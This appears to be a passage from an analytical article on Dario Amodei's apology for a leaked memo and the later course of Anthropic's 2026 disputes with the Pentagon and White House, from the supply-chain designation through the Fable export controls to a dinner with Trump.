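The apology is one paragraph in a statement that is mostly about the designation. Amodei wrote that he wanted to "apologize directly" for the post, without saying to whom. He did not mention Altman or OpenAI's employees, and he mentioned Trump only as the author of one of the announcements that came just before the post.

Amodei apologised "for the tone of the post", presumably conceding that he should not have called people "morons" or "a gullible bunch". That apology did not cover what he had said about whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. He went a little further when he added that the post "does not reflect my careful or considered views", which applies to its content as well as its tone. But he didn't say which views he had reconsidered, so readers can take the sentence as withdrawing nearly everything or nearly nothing.

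He also called the post "an out-of-date assessment of the current situation". That was fair for parts of it, since OpenAI had amended its contract on 2 March and Amodei was talking to the Pentagon again. His explanations of why Altman had signed and why the administration disliked Anthropic may have been wrong, but they were very unlikely to have become outdated in six days.

Amodei even took a small dig at OpenAI in the paragraph. Listing the events of 27 February, he described the Pentagon deal as one that "even OpenAI later characterized as confusing".

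Amodei denied that Anthropic was behind the leak, arguing that it was "not in our interest to escalate this situation". That is believable of the company, which was trying to negotiate at the time, but any employee who received the memo could have leaked it without instructions. Nobody seems to have publicly identified the source.

Amodei ended the statement by saying that Anthropic had much more in common with the Pentagon than it had differences. He had said almost the same thing at a Morgan Stanley event on the evening of 3 March, according to The Decoder, so his softer line on the Pentagon was not just a reaction to the leak.

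### What he told The Economist

Amodei apologised more fully that week in The Economist's *An interview with Dario Amodei* (2026), saying "I want to completely apologise for this memo" and admitting that it was not a very "considered or refined" version of his thinking. When the interviewer asked whether he would say sorry to Trump, he replied that he had apologised to "the people that I'm talking to" and was happy to speak to others in the administration. TBPN Digest identifies those people as his contacts at the Department of Defense.

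Amodei came closest to revising a claim when he suggested that OpenAI might have "improved" the terms of its contract since he wrote the memo. That does not withdraw his criticism, because the contract could have been weak on 27 February even if it improved on 2 March, and the clauses OpenAI published suggest that it was weak. He also hoped the AI companies could agree on common standards, though it didn't "have to be kumbaya".

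Some people thought he had apologised too much. Tangermann, in *Dario Amodei Issues Groveling Apology for Daring to Criticize Trump*, accused him of seeking the president's favour. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's announcement that week, in both the statement and the interview, that Anthropic would challenge the designation in court. Four days after the apology, the company sued the government, alleging retaliation. Amodei does not appear to have disowned any particular sentence of the memo since.

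### Altman's reply, the critics and the defenders

On the day of the apology, Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Nolan took this as a veiled answer to the line about "dictator-style praise".

Altman's remark is a weak criticism of Anthropic. The company had signed its Pentagon contract under Trump, and a private company in a democracy may ordinarily refuse to sell its product for particular purposes. The remark would apply better to a company that refused any work for an administration because of who had won the election.

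People who had sided with Anthropic mostly objected to the insult to OpenAI's staff. An anonymous Anthropic shareholder had a more practical complaint, telling the New York Post that any normal chief executive would know he was "risking a lot by saying this all in writing", according to an opinion column in The Washington Times (2026). The columnist thought any rational executive could have predicted the leak. It was harder to predict at the time, because Amodei's messages to his staff had rarely leaked before, but he had far more to lose than usual on 27 February.

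The best defence of the memo came almost four months later, when Kahn (2026) wrote in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* that Amodei's "diagnosis of the problem is likely correct". He compared Anthropic with companies whose leaders had courted Trump. After Trump threatened Mark Zuckerberg with life imprisonment, the Meta chief executive put a Trump loyalist on the company's board, ended its content moderation system and gave $1 million to the inauguration fund. Anthropic instead hired several of President Biden's AI officials and took its legal work away from two law firms that had settled with Trump.

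Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a right-leaning lobbying group that supports AI regulation, agreed with Amodei. He told Kahn that other technology companies had been willing to do whatever the administration wanted, but Anthropic had not.

Kahn makes a good case that the administration expected deference and resented Anthropic for withholding it. His account is weaker evidence that this is why Hegseth acted in February. In his own example, Zuckerberg's flattery did not get Trump to drop the government's antitrust case against Meta. Kahn and Steinhauser defended what Amodei wrote about the administration, but neither endorsed his account of Altman's motives.

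Gregory C. Allen, an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defended Amodei more than the memo. According to TBPN Digest's summary, Allen argued that Amodei had persuaded many AI researchers who distrusted the military to support defense work, even on autonomous weapons. He contrasted this with the employee revolt at Google over Project Maven, and thought that punishing Amodei over a Slack post could damage the government's relationship with Silicon Valley in a way that would be hard to repair.

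### Did the leak cause the designation?

At the time, it was reasonable to suspect that the leak had influenced the designation. Axios noted that days passed after Hegseth's post without a formal notice. The Pentagon then publicly confirmed the designation the day after the memo came out. Court records have since shown what happened in the days between.

| Date | The designation and the talks | The memo |
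|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the designation | Amodei writes the memo |
| 2 March | Michael writes the case for designating Anthropic | – |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the determination | – |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the letters; Michael emails Amodei that they are "very close" | The Information publishes the memo |
| 5 March | Amodei says talks have been productive and that Anthropic will sue | Amodei apologises |
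| 5–6 March | Michael says there is no active negotiation | – |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | – |

The Economist reports that the letters making the designation arrived hours after the leak, but they were dated the previous day, so the Pentagon had evidently meant to send them anyway. On 5 March, a senior Pentagon official explained the designation by saying that a vendor could not "insert itself into the chain of command", the argument the department had been making for weeks.

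Some accounts get the dates wrong. Amodei sent the memo to staff five days before he received the notice, but NDTV wrote that he sent it only hours before. Kahn dates the designation to April, a month after the leak, which makes the memo look like a possible cause.

### Did it damage the talks?

The leak came at a bad time. Amodei had told the Morgan Stanley audience that "we're going to try our very best" to resolve the dispute, and the Financial Times reported that he was negotiating directly with Michael, according to The Decoder.

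Anthropic's investors were also trying to calm things down. The company had recently raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and many people expected it to go public soon. Reuters reported on 3 March that some Anthropic investors had contacted the Trump administration. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were looking for a solution, and Amodei had spoken with Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

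But when Mathews (2026) interviewed six Anthropic investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, she found them divided. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the company's position but was disappointed that the dispute had become public, and pointed out that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would help Anthropic: "Contracts lost but millions of supporters won." None of the investors Mathews quotes complained about the memo, although her article appeared the day after it leaked.

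Jassy had more influence than any of them, but he doesn't seem to have used much of it on the Pentagon. Mathews cites a Semafor report that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up at a meeting with Hegseth.

Journalists quickly concluded that the memo had hurt the chances of a deal. Martin Peers of The Information wrote that stating "the unvarnished truth—in Amodei's view" would make it harder for Anthropic to get out of the dispute. He thought Amodei's best hope might be a full apology, at least for the remark about dictators. Axios reported that the memo had jeopardized the negotiations.

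Michael's messages are the best evidence of a change. In his 4 March email, he said the two sides were "very close" on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to a TechCrunch article copied by poweredbyai.app. After Amodei apologized the next day, Michael posted on X that he wanted to "end all speculation" and that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic.

Michael had reason to be angry about the memo, in which Amodei accused the Pentagon as well as OpenAI of lying. But Michael had publicly called Amodei a liar on 26 February and kept negotiating with him afterwards, so personal insults did not rule out talks.

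In his statement of 5 March, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would go to court and said that the talks had been productive. Either remark could also explain the reply. Michael had already complained that Anthropic used the negotiations for publicity, and his phrase about ending speculation reads more like an answer to Amodei's remark about the talks than to the memo. The leak, the letters and the threat of a lawsuit all came within about two days, so nobody outside the talks can say how much each one mattered.

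The underlying disagreement also continued after the anger faded. Weeks later, Axios reported that even if the Pentagon lifted the designation, the two sides could return to the same argument over "all lawful purposes".

### Why did the White House want Anthropic back?

Amodei's relations with the Trump administration had been poor well before the memo. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that he met administration officials and senators from both parties on 4 December 2025 to try to improve relations. Three months later he had much less goodwill, but he soon had something the government wanted.

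Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was so good at automating cyberattacks that the company released it only to a small group of organisations. Attackers might use a model like that to break into banks, while defenders could use it to find and fix weaknesses first. The Treasury and other agencies wanted access.

In April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. A Trump adviser told Axios, "Everyone's complaining," and said the matter had gone to Wiles so she could hear Amodei out. Both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the rest of the government's dealings with Anthropic, and both called the meeting productive.

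None of the officials Axios quoted gave Amodei's apology as a reason for the meeting. One who disliked Anthropic complained, "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," but conceded that it was working. Another said every agency except the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic. The apology may have made it easier for Wiles to meet Amodei, but she would have had little reason to without Mythos.

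Later that month, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models. One source told Axios the aim was to "save face and bring em back in". Officials held "table reads" of possible wording with companies from several industries to see how they might walk back an earlier directive against using Anthropic.

By then the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos even as the Pentagon fought Anthropic in court. The rest of the department could still use Claude, but without the latest updates and on older terms that both sides thought too restrictive. Tillipman, the procurement law expert, explained in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that if one agency in effect sets policy for the whole government through its own failed negotiation, other agencies that dislike the result will look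 for exceptions.

Hegseth remained critical of Anthropic even as relations improved. At the end of April, he told Congress that the company was "run by an ideological lunatic" who should not have sole control over what the Pentagon did.

### The June relapse

On Thursday 11 June, Jassy called Bessent to warn that users might be able to jailbreak Mythos and Fable, a version of the same model for wider commercial use. The government imposed export controls the next day. The White House's letter reached Anthropic at about 5:30 p.m. Eastern time, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The rules covered citizens of allied countries and foreign nationals in the United States, which would have included many Anthropic employees.

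Officials said they had asked for cooperation and met with indifference. In Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026), one of them said that some people in the administration had argued for giving Anthropic a chance and now questioned that. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. Kahn cites a Politico report that Amodei turned down a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily and Bessent told him this was "a bad decision".

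Anthropic was probably right on the technical question. More than 100 independent cybersecurity experts signed a letter saying that the jailbreak exposed no capability that other companies' models didn't already have.

A White House official said the episode had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth linked them anyway. According to The AI Daily Brief, he posted that his department had thrown Anthropic out three months earlier and that every passing day proved the decision right. The complaints in June were about Amodei's manner and his company's politics. The memo had given officials a vivid example of both, but they now had a new dispute with the company and did not need to bring up the memo.

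After the first phone calls, Amodei left Anthropic's negotiations to others, mainly his co-founder Tom Brown and Sarah Heck, who had served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term. The company had already hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with Republican ties, after the Pentagon dispute, and it recruited several former Trump officials. It also strengthened Fable's safeguards, and by 30 June the government had lifted its restrictions on the model.

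These changes suggest that Anthropic accepted part of the criticism of Amodei. In the memo, he had treated the administration's dislike as a consequence of acting with integrity. By summer, Anthropic was paying people to reduce that dislike, though it had not given up the two exceptions.

### Dinner with Trump

In early September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Michael replied on X the next day that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Lutnick's department had run the export controls, so he may have meant mostly Anthropic's conduct since June.

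Trump, whose vanity Amodei had mocked, then invited him to a private dinner at the White House on 27 September, after Amodei had missed a state dinner that Altman and other technology executives attended. Axios described the private dinner as their first one-on-one meeting. A senior official said that when Anthropic had raised the idea of a meeting months earlier, some people advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. The official did not mention the memo.

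Amodei received the invitation even though he and Trump disagreed about the pace of AI development. *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (Finley, 2026) reports that Amodei had called earlier in September for the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, while Trump wanted America to stay ahead of China. By then, fears about AI systems acting on their own had spread well beyond the industry, which gave Trump a reason to hear from one of the people warning about them. Axios later reported that Altman also backed the call for a slowdown, so the two rivals took the same side despite the insults of February.

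Two days after the dinner, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies. Several executives said they had signed a "morally binding" safety agreement after lunch with him, according to the *10/22* edition of CBS News' *The Takeout*. The agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic is one of the companies carrying it out. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the White House had named Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as having agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

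Investors evidently accepted the remaining risk. In October Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amodei's reputation and the company's feud with the Pentagon could harm the business, according to an article listed on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page. The company went public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, which the D.C. Circuit had upheld two days before the dinner, was still in force.
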